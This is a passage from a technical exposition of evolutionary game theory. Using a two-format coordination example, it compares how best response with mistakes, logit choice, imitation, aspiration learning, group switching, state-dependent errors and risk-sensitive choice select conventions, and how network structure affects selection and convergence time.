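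A stronger condition, half-dominance, restores a simple prediction. An action is half-dominant if it is the only best reply whenever the partner plays it with probability at least one half, however the remaining probability is divided among the other actions. With two actions, this is the same as risk dominance. Maruta, in *On the Relationship Between Risk-Dominance and Stochastic Stability*, calls the property global risk dominance and proves that in a finite coordination game, Young's process and that of Kandori and colleagues both select an equilibrium with this property.

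The reason is the same as in the two-action game. In a large population, more than half of the agents must err to upset a half-dominant convention, whichever actions they switch to, but fewer than half need to err to establish it.

None of the three formats is half-dominant. Z fails because it earns 4 against a partner equally likely to use X or Z, while Y earns 5. Y fails because it earns 6 against a partner equally likely to use Y or Z, while Z earns 6.5. X fails because it earns only 3 against a partner equally likely to use X or Y. The theorem therefore does not apply, and finding the selected format requires counting mistakes. If two agents on Z earned 11 instead of 8, Z would be half-dominant and would be selected.

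Even an action that no agent would deliberately choose can change the outcome. Weidenholzer reports an argument by Kim and Wong that adding one such action can make any strict equilibrium the long-run prediction in a well-mixed population. Suppose the formats example gains a faulty third format, C, which is always worse to use than A or B. An agent using C loses 900 per partner, and each partner loses 300 if using A or 600 if using B. If one agent in an all-B population of 100 uses C by mistake, every other agent would earn −306 in total by staying with B and −300 by switching to A, so A takes over. One mistake is now enough to move the population away from B, while moving it away from A still takes 40 mistakes.

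On a ring, a single C user can push only its two neighbours from B to A. Once it corrects its mistake, it leaves a short block of A users, who switch back to B because B users surround them. Weidenholzer shows that the risk-dominant convention therefore survives the addition of dominated actions on a large enough ring.

### What the prediction assumes

The derivation relies on myopic agents. An agent in an all-B population does not consider whether switching to A might help get others to switch.

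Mistakes must also be independent. At a 1% error rate, the chance that 60 particular agents all err in the same round is 10<sup>−120</sup>, but a single faulty software update could move every agent to A. If updates that moved every agent to A and updates that moved every agent to B each occurred once in a million rounds, the population would spend about half its time on each format, and the comparison of 60 with 40 would hardly matter.

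Agents might also coordinate their moves on purpose. Avrachenkov and Singh (2015), in *Stochastic Coalitional Better-response Dynamics and Strong Nash Equilibrium*, let randomly formed groups switch together whenever every member gains. In symmetric games with two players and two actions, their process always selects the payoff-dominant equilibrium. Agents who are sure of moving together don't risk a mismatch, so B's safety gives it no advantage. Two agents on B can move to A together and earn 5 each, while two agents on A have no joint move that benefits both.

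The error rate in these models does not depend on how much payoff an agent loses by making a mistake. An agent that errs in an all-B population loses 3 per partner, and one that errs in an all-A population loses 2, yet both errors have probability ε. If agents erred at different rates in the two conventions, counting mistakes would not be enough to determine which convention is selected.

Finally, the payoffs must stay fixed until the population reaches its long-run distribution. An operator who makes receivers reject mismatched work reverses the prediction at once. Ellison points out that in large well-mixed populations, history largely determines play over any finite period. When all 100 agents revise in every round and err 1% of the time, a population on A has a roughly 10<sup>−52</sup> chance of moving to B in each round.

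## Logit choice and the selection of the potential maximiser

Under logit choice, agents are less likely to make a mistake the more payoff it would lose them, whereas counting mistakes treats all mistakes as equally likely. In games with an exact potential, logit choice also gives a formula for the long-run probability of every state at any noise level.

### Exact potentials

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced exact potentials in their 1996 paper *Potential Games*. An exact potential is a function Φ that assigns a number to each state of the population. Whenever only one agent changes its action, Φ must change by exactly as much as that agent's payoff.

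The score used earlier to show that best response settles down is an exact potential for the formats game. It adds 2 for each A–A link, 3 for each B–B link and 0 for each mismatch. When an agent with *d* neighbours, *m* of them on A, switches from B to A, the score and the agent's payoff both change by 5*m* − 3*d*.

The values 2 and 3 are what an agent loses by switching away from A and B, respectively, when its neighbour does not switch. The potential therefore does not measure the population's total payoff. Two linked A users earn 10 in total and two linked B users earn 6, but the B–B link has the higher potential.

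Monderer and Shapley also gave a test for whether a game has an exact potential. Two agents switch actions in turn and then switch back in the same order, and the test adds up the switching agent's gain at each step. An exact potential exists if and only if the sum is zero for every such loop. In the formats game, the sum is zero for the loop that starts with both agents on A. The first agent loses 2 by moving to B, the second gains 3 by following, the first loses 3 by going back to A alone, and the second gains 2 by rejoining it.

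### Logit choice

An agent that revises by logit choice picks each action with probability proportional to exp(payoff/τ), where τ is the noise level. With two formats, the probability of choosing A is 1/(1 + exp(−(5*m* − 3*d*)/τ)). As τ approaches zero, the agent almost always plays a best response, and when τ is very large, it chooses each format with probability close to 1/2. Many papers use the inverse, 1/τ, and call it rationality. Physicists often write the same rule with a hyperbolic tangent.

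For an agent on a ring with τ = 1, the probabilities are as follows.

| Neighbours on A | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.25% |
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 26.9% |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 98.2% |

An agent surrounded by B users errs 0.25% of the time, and one surrounded by A users errs 1.8% of the time.

### The long-run distribution

Suppose one randomly chosen agent revises its action at each step by logit choice with noise level τ. Lawrence Blume showed in *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction* (1993) that if the game has an exact potential Φ, the long-run probability of each state is proportional to exp(Φ/τ).

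To derive this, take two states, *s* and *s*′, that differ only in one agent's action, and let that agent earn *u* in *s* and *u*′ in *s*′. With *N* agents, the chance of moving from *s* to *s*′ in one step is 1/*N* times exp(*u*′/τ) divided by the sum of exp(*u*/τ) and exp(*u*′/τ). The chance of moving back is the same except that the numerator is exp(*u*/τ), because the other agents' actions are unchanged and the agent faces the same two payoffs. A move from *s* to *s*′ is therefore exp((*u*′ − *u*)/τ) times as likely as a move back. Since Φ is an exact potential, this factor equals exp((Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*))/τ).

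Suppose the probability of each state is proportional to exp(Φ/τ). Then *s* is less likely than *s*′, but a population in *s* is more likely to move to *s*′ than one in *s*′ is to move to *s*. The two factors are equal, so the population moves from *s* to *s*′ as often as it moves back. This holds for every such pair of states, so the probabilities stay the same from one step to the next. Because logit choice can lead from any state to any other, this is the only long-run distribution.

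Physicists call this a Gibbs distribution and use it to describe magnets, whose atoms tend to align with their neighbours. *Exact Solution of Spatial and Network Logit Games* (Konno and Ioannides, 2018) credits Blume with recognizing that logit choice can produce this distribution.

A ring of 20 agents has 20 links, so Φ is 40 when everyone uses A and 60 when everyone uses B. With τ = 1, all-B is e<sup>20</sup>, or about 485 million, times as likely as all-A. Summing exp(Φ) over all states of the ring shows that the population spends 92.5% of its time at exactly all-B.

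One convention can be far more likely than the other even when neither is common. With τ = 2, all-B is still about 22,000 times as likely as all-A, but all agents use B only 15% of the time. About 17% of agents use A at any moment, because each mixed state is less likely than all-B but there are far more of them. As τ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the states with the highest Φ, so these potential maximisers are the stochastically stable states.

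### Why the potential favours the risk-dominant convention

The same construction works for any symmetric coordination game with two actions. Each link where both agents use the same action adds to the potential the amount either agent would lose by switching alone, and each mismatched link adds zero. The potential is therefore at most the number of links times the larger of the two losses. On a connected network, it reaches that maximum only when every agent uses the action with the larger loss, which is by definition the risk-dominant one.

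In *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, Montanari and Saberi (2008) reach the same conclusion for logit choice on any network. The network's shape doesn't affect which convention is selected, but the number of links affects the odds. If all 20 agents are linked to each other, there are 190 links, so with τ = 1 all-B is e<sup>190</sup> times as likely as all-A.

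Logit choice also breaks ties left by counting mistakes. In a well-mixed population of four, both conventions are stochastically stable under constant error rates. Under logit choice, only B is stochastically stable, because its potential over the six links is 18, compared with 12 for A.

### Payoffs that depend on a whole group

The agreement with risk dominance can fail when payoffs do not come from pairwise interactions. Suppose three agents share a job. Format A gives each agent a payoff of 10 if all three use it and nothing otherwise, while format B always gives 3. Moving from all-B to all-A takes two mistakes, after which the third agent gains by switching to A. Moving from all-A to all-B takes only one, so counting mistakes selects B.

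Logit choice selects A. *The logit-response dynamics* (Alós-Ferrer and Netzer, 2010) develops a method like Young's that adds up waste instead of mistakes. The waste of a step is the payoff that the revising agents give up by not playing their best responses. Leaving all-B takes two mistakes that waste 3 each, for a total of 6, while leaving all-A takes a single mistake that wastes 7.

The potential gives the same answer. If the potential is 0 at all-B, it falls to −3 when one agent uses A and to −6 when two do, then rises to 1 when the third joins them and gains 7.

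If each partner is equally likely to use either format, independently, A yields 10 only a quarter of the time, an average of 2.5, so the test for risk dominance favours B. The potential adds up the gains of agents who switch to A in turn, when zero, one and then two others already use it. It therefore favours A if A is the better reply when the number of others using it is equally likely to be zero, one or two. A then yields 3.33 on average. If payoffs come from pairs, the two beliefs lead to the same choice, because only the average number of partners using A matters, and that average is one under both beliefs.

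### More than two formats

With three formats, logit choice and constant error rates can select different conventions even when all payoffs come from pairs. The following table is the same as the three-format example in the previous section, except that an agent using X with a partner using Y now earns 5 instead of 0.

| Payoff to the agent | Partner uses X | Partner uses Y | Partner uses Z |
|---|---|---|---|
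| Agent uses X | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Agent uses Y | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Agent uses Z | 0 | 5 | 8 |

Both agents on a link now always earn the same amount, so that amount can serve as the link's potential. Logit choice selects Z, which has the highest potential on every link. With constant error rates, a well-mixed population of 100 still ends up on Y, because leaving Y takes more mistakes than reaching it. It takes 38 agents mistakenly choosing X to move the population from Z to Y, 17 mistakenly choosing Z to move it from X to Y, and at least 40 mistakes to leave Y.

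The two rules differ because the path from Z to Y with the fewest mistakes, which is the likeliest under constant errors, includes mistakes that greatly reduce an agent's payoff. The first agent that moves from Z to X loses 792 in total, while one that moves from Z to Y loses 297, so under logit choice with τ = 1 the move to X is less likely by a factor of e<sup>495</sup>. No action satisfies half-dominance, the stronger version of risk dominance that guarantees an answer with more than two actions, because Y is a better reply than Z to a partner equally likely to use X or Z.

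### Agents with different leanings

An exact potential can also select an equilibrium when agents have different preferences. Suppose that five agents on the 20-agent ring earn a bonus of 5 for using A, whatever their neighbours do. They prefer A if at least one neighbour uses it, while the other fifteen prefer A only if both neighbours use it. If neighbours are equally likely to use either format, A is the better reply for the five and B for the fifteen, so risk dominance does not select a single format.

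The bonuses add 5 to the potential for each of the five agents that uses A, so all-A has a potential of 65 and all-B still has 60. With the same agents and payoffs, the potential maximiser depends on where these five agents sit. If they are spread evenly around the ring, it is all-A. If they sit side by side, it is the state where they use A and everyone else uses B. The four A–A links in that state contribute 8, the fourteen B–B links 42 and the bonuses 25, for a total of 75.

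### When there is no exact potential

Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2016), in *On the convergence of logit-response to (strict) Nash equilibria*, call the selection of potential maximisers a "knife-edge result". The selection can fail even in games with a weighted potential, where changes in each agent's payoff match changes in the potential only after they are divided by a constant specific to that agent.

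Suppose two agents play the formats game, but the first earns 12 instead of 5 when both use A. If one agent switches from A to B while the other stays, the first would lose 9 and the second would lose 2. Either would lose 3 by switching from B to A while the other stays. If the first agent's payoffs are divided by 12 and the second's by 5, the game has an exact potential, and A maximises it. A is also risk-dominant. For two players with different payoffs, Harsanyi and Selten compare the products of these losses, which are 9 × 2 = 18 for A and 3 × 3 = 9 for B.

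Logit choice nevertheless selects B. A mistake by one agent is enough for the pair to leave a convention, and the smallest payoff loss from such a mistake is 2 when both use A and 3 when both use B. The first agent's large stake in A does not protect the convention, because the second agent can end it.

Multiplying an agent's payoffs by a constant has the same effect on its choices as dividing its noise level by that constant. The formula therefore generally fails when agents have different noise levels, or when they respond to their average payoff per neighbour and some have more neighbours than others. Blume and Durlauf, in *Equilibrium Concepts for Social Interaction Models*, find that equilibria in the form of a Gibbs distribution typically do not exist, because they require agents to be very similar.

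Small departures from a potential game may matter less. *Dynamics in near-potential games* (Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2013) shows that games close to a potential game inherit many of its properties. Under logit choice, the potential of the nearby potential game approximately determines the long-run distribution.

### When influence runs one way

An exact potential for the formats game also requires each link to affect the payoffs of both agents it connects. Suppose the first agent earns the usual payoffs from matching the second, but the second earns the same whatever either of them does. Around the loop in Monderer and Shapley's test, the first agent loses 2 and then 3 while the second agent's payoff doesn't change. The changes sum to −5 rather than zero, so no exact potential exists.

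The second agent picks a format at random each time it revises, and the first copies it. When τ is close to zero, they are both on A three eighths of the time, both on B three eighths of the time, and mismatched the remaining quarter. B is still the safer choice for the only agent that cares about matching, but this doesn't affect how often each convention prevails.

### When agents revise at the same time

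Blume's formula applies when only one agent revises at a time. *Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local Interaction Games* (Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, 2012) studies the opposite extreme, where every agent revises at every step. Its results give the following long-run probabilities for two agents in the formats game with τ = 1.

| State | One agent revises at a time | Both revise at once |
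|---|---|---|
| Both on A | 25.1% | 8.1% |
| Both on B | 68.1% | 51.2% |
| Mismatched | 6.8% | 40.7% |

When both agents revise at once, each responds to what the other did in the previous step, so their current choices are independent of each other. Mismatches become six times as common, but the average number of agents on A stays at 0.57.

Auletta and colleagues prove that simultaneous revision does not change the average number of users on any bipartite network, meaning one whose agents can be divided into two groups with links only between the groups. Examples are a square grid and a ring with an even number of agents. If all agents on such a network revise at once, each group responds only to the other group's previous choices. The process therefore splits into two independent histories, each alternating between the groups, and the long-run probability of a state is the product of the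 probabilities of each group's choices under one-at-a-time revision. On the 20-agent ring with τ = 1, simultaneous revision reduces the time spent at all-B only from 92.5% to about 90%.

The effect is much larger if neither convention is risk-dominant. For two agents, Auletta and colleagues find that all four states are then equally likely at every noise level, so the agents are mismatched half the time. The average number of users of either convention cannot reveal this mismatch, because it is one both when the agents are mismatched and when they match but spend half their time on each convention.

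When agents revise simultaneously, fewer games also have a simple formula for long-run behaviour. Auletta and colleagues show that the long-run process is reversible only if the potential is a sum of terms that each involve two agents. In a reversible process, the population moves between any two states equally often in each direction. The job shared by three agents has an exact potential, but that potential is not a sum of two-agent terms.

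In some games, even occasional simultaneous revision changes which states are stable. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer discuss a game where two agents earn 1 each unless both choose B, in which case they earn nothing. If both are on A, either can switch to B without losing payoff as long as the other stays, so both can switch at once and reach the worst state without any waste. That state is therefore stochastically stable, although it is not an equilibrium and has the lowest potential.

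In coordination games with a risk-dominant action, selection depends less on the timing of revisions. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2015), in *Robust stochastic stability*, prove that logit choice selects the potential maximiser regardless of who revises when, provided that the game is symmetric, each agent has two actions, and an action becomes more attractive as more agents use it. The formats game in a well-mixed population meets these conditions. Montanari and Saberi find that on networks, when noise is low, the risk-dominant convention prevails even if all agents revise at once.

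### Coordination at a fixed noise level

Real agents' choices may always be too noisy for the low-noise limit to describe. *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality* (Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos, 2026) therefore holds the noise fixed and examines how the network affects the long-run probability that every agent uses the risk-dominant action.

They study a stag hunt in which an agent can join a task or stay out. For each neighbour, joining earns 1 − θ if the neighbour joins too and −θ if it does not, while staying out earns 0. The difficulty θ is the adoption threshold for joining. The formats game leads to the same choices as this stag hunt with θ = 0.6 and payoffs five times as large, because an agent that uses A instead of B gains 2 if the neighbour uses A and loses 3 if it does not.

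Wang and colleagues prove that the probability of full coordination on the risk-dominant action rises as noise falls and as links are added. In the formats game, a new link adds 3 to the potential of all-B and of every other state in which both newly linked agents use B. It adds 2 or nothing to states in which either agent uses A. The link therefore widens all-B's lead over those states and leaves its lead over the rest unchanged.

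For regular networks, where every agent has *K* neighbours, Wang and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the probability of full coordination. For the formats game it is (1 + exp(−*K*/(2τ)))<sup>−*N*</sup>. The noise level at which the bound guarantees a given probability is proportional to *K*. When agents have few neighbours, the bound can be well below the actual probability. On the 20-agent ring with τ = 1, the bound is 0.2% and the actual probability is 92.5%. With ten neighbours each, the bound rises to 87%.

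These benefits depend on agents summing their payoffs over all their links, so that an agent with more neighbours has more at stake. If agents on a regular network instead responded to their average payoff per neighbour, this would be equivalent to multiplying τ by *K*. All-B would then be exp(*N*/(2τ)) times as likely as all-A for any *K*.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that a fixed number of links should be spread as evenly as possible. The potential of all-B depends only on the number of links, so the best network is the one that gives the least total weight to all other states. One reason to spread links evenly is that poorly connected agents stray easily. With τ = 1, the state in which only one agent departs from all-B is e<sup>−18</sup> times as likely as all-B if that agent has six links, but about 5% as likely if it has one. Moving five of one agent's six links to another agent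 therefore makes the first much less reliable and hardly improves the second.

Wang and colleagues prove that regular networks are best when noise is very high. At intermediate levels, they prove only that regular networks maximise a lower bound on the probability, and leave open whether they maximise the probability itself. In their numerical comparison of networks with 14 agents and 42 links, the regular network did better than randomly generated irregular ones.

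For large networks, they argue that regular networks are best at every noise level. To show this, they treat the potential of a randomly chosen state as normally distributed. This approximation is accurate for typical states, but when noise is low, a few highly coordinated states contribute most of the total weight. For the formats game on a ring with τ = 1, the approximation gives all-B a probability greater than 1. The large-network argument is therefore convincing only when noise is high enough.

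Full coordination is also a demanding standard for a large population. On a ring of 1,000 agents with τ = 1, all agents use B at the same time only about 2% of the time, although on average 99.4% of them use it. A higher probability of full coordination also does not mean higher payoffs. In the formats game, adding links or reducing noise makes the population use B more reliably, which pays each agent 3 per neighbour, even though each would earn 5 per neighbour if everyone used A.

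## Revision rules that select a different convention

In the formats game, both logit choice and best response with equally likely mistakes lead a large population to B in the long run. Other revision rules can lead the same agents, with the same payoffs, to A or leave them permanently split.

### Copying the format that earned more

Imitators choose a format based on what its users actually earned, whereas best responders work out what each format would earn them. In *Efficient equilibrium selection in evolutionary games with random matching*, Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996) studied imitators who meet one random partner per round and then switch to the format whose users earned more on average in that round. As mistakes become rarer, these agents settle on the payoff-dominant convention, A.

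Suppose 100 agents use B, two of them switch to A by mistake, and the two happen to meet. They earn 5 each while everyone else earns 3, so the others copy them. Two mistakes are enough to move the population from B to A. A best responder would have kept using B, because at most two of its 99 potential partners use A.

Leaving A takes at least 29 mistakes. If 29 agents switch to B by mistake and all meet A users, the other 42 A users meet each other, and the 71 A users earn 2.96 on average, just below B's 3. With 28 mistakes, A users earn at least 3.06 on average, which is still above B's 3.

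The result depends on random matching as well as imitation. Under random matching, a few A users can by luck earn more than B users in a round, and the others then copy them. In the original model of Kandori and colleagues, agents also compare average earnings, but everyone meets everyone, so leaving B takes 61 mistakes.

Miękisz shows in *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players* that which convention is selected depends on population size and on how many agents revise at once. Very small populations can favour the risk-dominant convention. In the formats game, only B is stochastically stable with two agents, both conventions are stochastically stable with four or six, and only A is with eight or more.

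B can prevail again in very large populations if agents revise one at a time. A lucky meeting then converts at most one agent before everyone meets a new partner. With many users of each format, the effects of lucky meetings average out, and A earns more than B only when more than about 60% of agents use A. Miękisz proves that, under this revision rule, for any sufficiently low, fixed error rate, a large enough population spends most of its time with few agents using the payoff-dominant action. If everyone revises at once, a single lucky round can convert the whole population, and A prevails regardless of population size.

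On a fixed network, A users do not need luck to meet each other repeatedly. *Experience-weighted attraction learning in network coordination games* (Guo, 2023) describes Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer's result that, under mild conditions on the network, only the payoff-dominant convention can spread from a small group to everyone when agents copy the best earner. But under best response, Morris's limit of one half prevents A from spreading on any network.

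How far agents can see affects whether A spreads. Suppose three adjacent agents on a ring use A and all the others use B. The middle A user earns 10 in total, the two end A users earn 5 each, and every B user earns 6. If agents can see two steps in each direction, a B user next to the A block sees the agent earning 10 and copies it, and A spreads around the ring. If agents see only their immediate neighbours, that B user sees nobody earning more than 6 and stays on B. The A user beside it copies the middle agent and stays on A, so the boundary does not move.

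With the wider view, three mistakes are enough to move a ring of 100 agents from B to A. Moving it back takes 34 mistakes, because B users must break up every run of three A users.

Agents can also learn from their own experience. In Guo's model, each agent keeps a score for each format. The score rises with the payoffs the format brings and fades over time. If agents choose very noisily or forget quickly, they all end up favouring the risk-dominant format, even if they all favoured the other at first. If they choose accurately or have long memories, several outcomes remain possible.

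### Giving up a format that disappoints

*Muddling Through* (Binmore and Samuelson, 1994) models learning itself as noisy. From time to time, an agent compares its average payoff, plus a random shock, with a fixed aspiration level. If the total falls short, the agent abandons its format and copies a randomly chosen agent, with a small chance of adopting the opposite format by mistake.

Which convention wins depends on how often users of each format give it up. In a large population, the long-run probability of having one more A user equals the probability of having the current number, multiplied by the ratio of a B user's chance of giving up B to an A user's chance of giving up A. Multiplying these ratios from all-B to all-A gives the odds of A against B. A therefore wins if the logarithm of a B user's chance of giving up B, averaged over all possible shares of A users, exceeds the same average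 for an A user giving up A.

Suppose an agent's chance of giving up its current format in the formats game falls linearly with its payoff, from 40% at a payoff of 3 to 1% at a payoff of 5. When nearly everyone uses A, a B user is 40 times as likely to give up its format as an A user. When nearly everyone uses B, an A user earns almost nothing and gives up 98.5% of the time, but that is only about 2.5 times as often as a B user. The population moves toward B from a wider range of states, but it settles on A because the pull toward A is stronger.

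If agents earning 5 instead gave up 10% of the time, B would win. If the probability of giving up changes linearly with payoff, A wins only if an agent earning 5 is less than about 11% as likely to give up as one earning 3. Binmore and Samuelson prove that their process always selects a convention that is both risk-dominant and payoff-dominant when one exists. When the two criteria conflict, the process can select the payoff-dominant convention but need not.

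Binmore and Samuelson's process also needs only one mistake to start a transition, since noisy learning can then complete it. In an example with 100 agents, a threshold of 33 opponents and an error rate of 0.1%, the expected wait is about 300,000 periods, compared with 1.7 × 10<sup>72</sup> in the model of Kandori and colleagues. Binmore and Samuelson also let learning rules compete, and find conditions under which the surviving rules select the risk-dominant convention after all.

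### Switching as a group

Avrachenkov and Singh found that A is also selected when agents can switch in groups whose members all gain. More generally, they prove that every strong Nash equilibrium, meaning one that no group can leave with a gain for all its members, is stochastically stable. All-A is such an equilibrium, but all-B is not.

The result depends on how large the groups can be. In a well-mixed population of 100 on B, each agent earns 297. If a group moves to A, each member earns 5 for every other member, so the group needs at least 61 agents for its members to gain. On a ring, the whole population has to move, because in any smaller group someone still has a neighbour on B and would drop from 6 to 5 or less. If such large groups never form, all-B is also safe from deliberate group moves, and the outcome depends on mistakes again.

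### When error rates depend on the state

Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, go further and argue that rare mistakes can support any strict equilibrium. They start from four premises:

1. Without mistakes, the population can settle on any strict equilibrium.
2. With mistakes, the population can get from any state to any other, and its behaviour approaches the mistake-free process as error rates approach zero.
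3. The chance of leaving a state by mistake depends on the error rate in that state.
4. Error rates can differ between states and can approach zero at different speeds.

From these premises, they prove that suitably chosen small error rates can bring the population's long-run behaviour arbitrarily close to any long-run distribution of the mistake-free process. In the formats game, such rates can make the population spend nearly all its time on A, nearly all on B, or any chosen share on each. Lowering the error rate in one convention relative to the other makes the population stay there longer. Adjusting the rates in this way can also produce any division of time among more than two conventions.

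The example in their paper has the same 60% and 40% thresholds as the formats game. Suppose agents make mistakes at rate ε when B is the best response and ε<sup>α</sup> when A is. With 100 agents, the chance of leaving B in a given round is roughly ε<sup>60</sup>, and the chance of leaving A is roughly ε<sup>40α</sup>. If α is above 1.5, A is harder to leave, even though leaving it takes fewer mistakes.

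The fourth premise matters most. If errors on A are always a tenth as common as errors on B, both rates approach zero at the same speed and B is still selected in the limit. But at a fixed noise level, the same difference can remove most or all of B's advantage. With error rates of 1% on B and 0.1% on A, the chance of leaving either convention is about 10<sup>−120</sup> per round. The odds in favour of B are then roughly even, compared with 10<sup>40</sup> to 1 when both rates were 1%.

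Bergin and Lipman give a reason to expect fewer deviations on A. If deviations are experiments, agents already earning the highest payoff in the game have little reason to try anything else, whereas agents on B may experiment in the hope of reaching A. They also cite work by Blume in which the more often the population has visited a state, the less agents experiment there. States that the population happens to visit early can then become hard to leave, so history again affects the outcome.

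### Theories of error

Bergin and Lipman conclude that predictions need a theory of why agents err. The leading candidate is that errors are rarer when they lose the agent more payoff. van Damme and Weibull (2000), in *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities*, derive this from the effort it takes to avoid mistakes. Each agent chooses its own error probability. Each further reduction takes more effort than the last, and eliminating errors entirely would take infinite effort. The agent reduces its error probability until the effort of a further reduction, measured in payoff units, equals the payoff it would save.

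An agent who makes a mistake loses 2 per partner when everyone uses A and 3 when everyone uses B, so agents take more care under B and each mistake is less likely. The larger loss also means that it takes more mistakes to leave B than to leave A. Both are true of the risk-dominant convention in every symmetric game with two actions.

For larger games, van Damme and Weibull need conditions on the cost of care to ensure that all error rates approach zero at the same speed. One cost function in their paper makes errors about 1.5 times as common on A as on B when the cost of care is low. Counting mistakes remains valid when the ratio is fixed like this. When the conditions fail, there may be no unique prediction.

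Kolstad, in *Evolution with endogenous mutations*, argues that this result comes from assuming that agents consider payoff losses when they choose how careful to be, not from the cost of care. Agents who instead considered their current payoffs might deviate less on A, where they earn 5, than on B, where they earn 3.

Blume (1994), in *How Noise Matters*, shows that a revision rule selects the risk-dominant convention if an agent's odds of choosing the better format depend only on how much better it is, not on which format it is. Equally likely mistakes and logit choice both have this symmetry.

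In the formats game, A's advantage over B rises from −3 when nobody uses A to 2 when everyone does. Under Blume's condition, the pull towards B when A is worse by some amount exactly offsets the pull towards A when it is better by the same amount. The pulls between −2 and 2 therefore cancel out, leaving only the range from −3 to −2, where agents prefer B.

Blume also proves that if the symmetry fails, there is some coordination game in which the noise selects the other convention. For example, if agents follow logit choice but respond more than 2.25 times as strongly to a payoff difference when it favours A, the noise selects A in the formats game. A theory of errors therefore restores a definite prediction, but evidence about agents' actual errors is needed to tell which theory applies and whether copies of the same model err independently.

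### Attitudes to risk

Agents can also differ in how they value an uncertain payoff *R*. Mohammadi and colleagues replace its average, E[*R*], with (1/ρ) ln E[e<sup>ρ*R*</sup>]. For small ρ, this is roughly the average plus ρ/2 times the variance, so an agent seeks risk when ρ is positive and avoids it when ρ is negative.

The main example is a game in which the first action earns 4 if the partner matches it and 0 otherwise, while the second earns 2 against the first and 3 against itself. When mistakes are equally likely, a large population selects the payoff-dominant first action if ρ is above about 0.28 and the safer second action if it is below. Agents who care only about averages therefore select the second action.

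In the formats game, B always earns 3, so agents' attitude to risk changes only the value of A. By their formula, A's adoption threshold is (e<sup>3ρ</sup> − 1)/(e<sup>5ρ</sup> − 1), which is 96% at ρ = −1, close to 60% when ρ is near zero, and 13% at ρ = 1. If all mistakes are equally likely, a large population selects A once the threshold falls below 50%, at ρ ≈ 0.16. Under logit choice, it switches to A at ρ ≈ 0.25. Mildly risk-seeking agents with ρ = 0.2 therefore select A when mistakes are equally likely, but B under logit choice.

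Mohammadi and colleagues prove that large populations select the convention with the higher payoff, whatever their attitude to risk, if the worst-case payoff of its action is at least as good as that of the other action. A has the higher payoff, and it meets this condition when receivers reject mismatched work, because the worst-case payoff is then zero for both formats.

Risk attitudes can also vary within a population. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang, 2026) studies two groups with different values of ρ. The more risk-seeking group makes up a share *p* of the population and has an adoption threshold of *t*<sub>1</sub> for A, while the other group's threshold is *t*<sub>2</sub>. If *p* lies between *t*<sub>1</sub> and *t*<sub>2</sub>, the more risk-seeking group can stay on A while the other stays on B.

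This split is the long-run outcome when leaving it takes more mistakes than reaching it. In a large population, moving from all-B to the split requires a share *t*<sub>1</sub> of agents to err, and moving back requires a share *p* − *t*<sub>1</sub>, which is larger if *p* is above 2*t*<sub>1</sub>. Similarly, moving from the split to all-A takes more mistakes than moving back if *p* is below 2*t*<sub>2</sub> − 1. The split is the only stochastically stable outcome when both conditions hold, which is possible only if the thresholds differ by more than one half.

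In the formats game, the threshold is 1.8% for agents with ρ = 2 and 85% for agents with ρ = −0.5. The population stays split if between about 4% and 69% of agents are risk-seeking. When 30% are, A users earn 1.5 on average and B users earn 3, so the overall average is 2.55. Everyone would do better if all agents used A, even given their own attitudes to risk, and the average would be higher even if all agents used B.

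Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang also ask how a planner could steer a population to the payoff-dominant convention by making some agents more risk-seeking. They find that the planner must change enough agents and change each of them enough. Changing more agents cannot make up for changing each too little, or the reverse. If all agents in the formats game start out risk-neutral and an operator raises ρ to 2 for fewer than about 4% of them, the population stays on B. Between 4% and 20%, it splits. Above 20%, everyone ends up on A, including the agents whose risk attitude did not change.

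The table below gives the long-run outcome in the formats game under each revision rule, assuming a large population and rare mistakes unless otherwise noted.

| Revision rule | Convention selected | Premise that decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best response with equally likely mistakes | B | Only the number of mistakes matters |
| Logit choice | B | Only the size of the payoff difference matters, not which format is better |
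| Copying the format that earned more, one random partner per round | A; B if agents revise singly and the population is very large for its error rate | A few lucky meetings can make A look better |
| Copying the best earner within two steps on a ring | A | A users cluster, and others can see the highest earners |
| Giving up when payoffs disappoint | A or B | How rarely agents earning 5 give up, compared with those earning 3 |
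| Switching in groups | A | Groups can be large enough for every member to gain |
| Best response with error rates that depend on the state | Either | Errors can vanish faster in one convention than in the other |
| Risk-sensitive best response, same attitude for all | A if ρ is above about 0.16, otherwise B | Risk-seeking agents overlook the danger of a mismatch |
| Risk-sensitive best response, mixed attitudes | A, B or a lasting split | The groups' thresholds can lie far apart |

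## How long selection takes on different networks

Even when B is the correct long-run prediction for the formats game, the agents may take longer to reach it than any system will last. At a 1% error rate, 100 well-mixed agents on A have about a 10<sup>−52</sup> chance of moving to B in each round. If they revise once a second, the expected wait is about 10<sup>52</sup> seconds, while the universe is less than 10<sup>18</sup> seconds old. An operator therefore can't use the long-run prediction to work out which format the agents will be using next year.

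All-A is metastable here, which means that it lasts a very long time once the population reaches it, even though it is not the long-run prediction. Whether a convention is metastable depends on the noise level, population size and network shape.

### From payoffs to conformity and bias

Two numbers are enough to describe logit choice between two formats in a well-mixed population. Let *m* be the share of agents on A minus the share on B, so that *m* runs from −1 (all-B) to 1 (all-A) and the share on A is (1 + *m*)/2. Suppose agents respond to their average payoff per partner instead of the sum, so that a given noise level τ has the same effect in a population of any size.

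Let *L*<sub>A</sub> and *L*<sub>B</sub> be what an agent loses by leaving A or B alone. An agent gains *L*<sub>A</sub> by using A instead of B with a partner on A, and loses *L*<sub>B</sub> by doing so with a partner on B. Its average gain from choosing A is therefore

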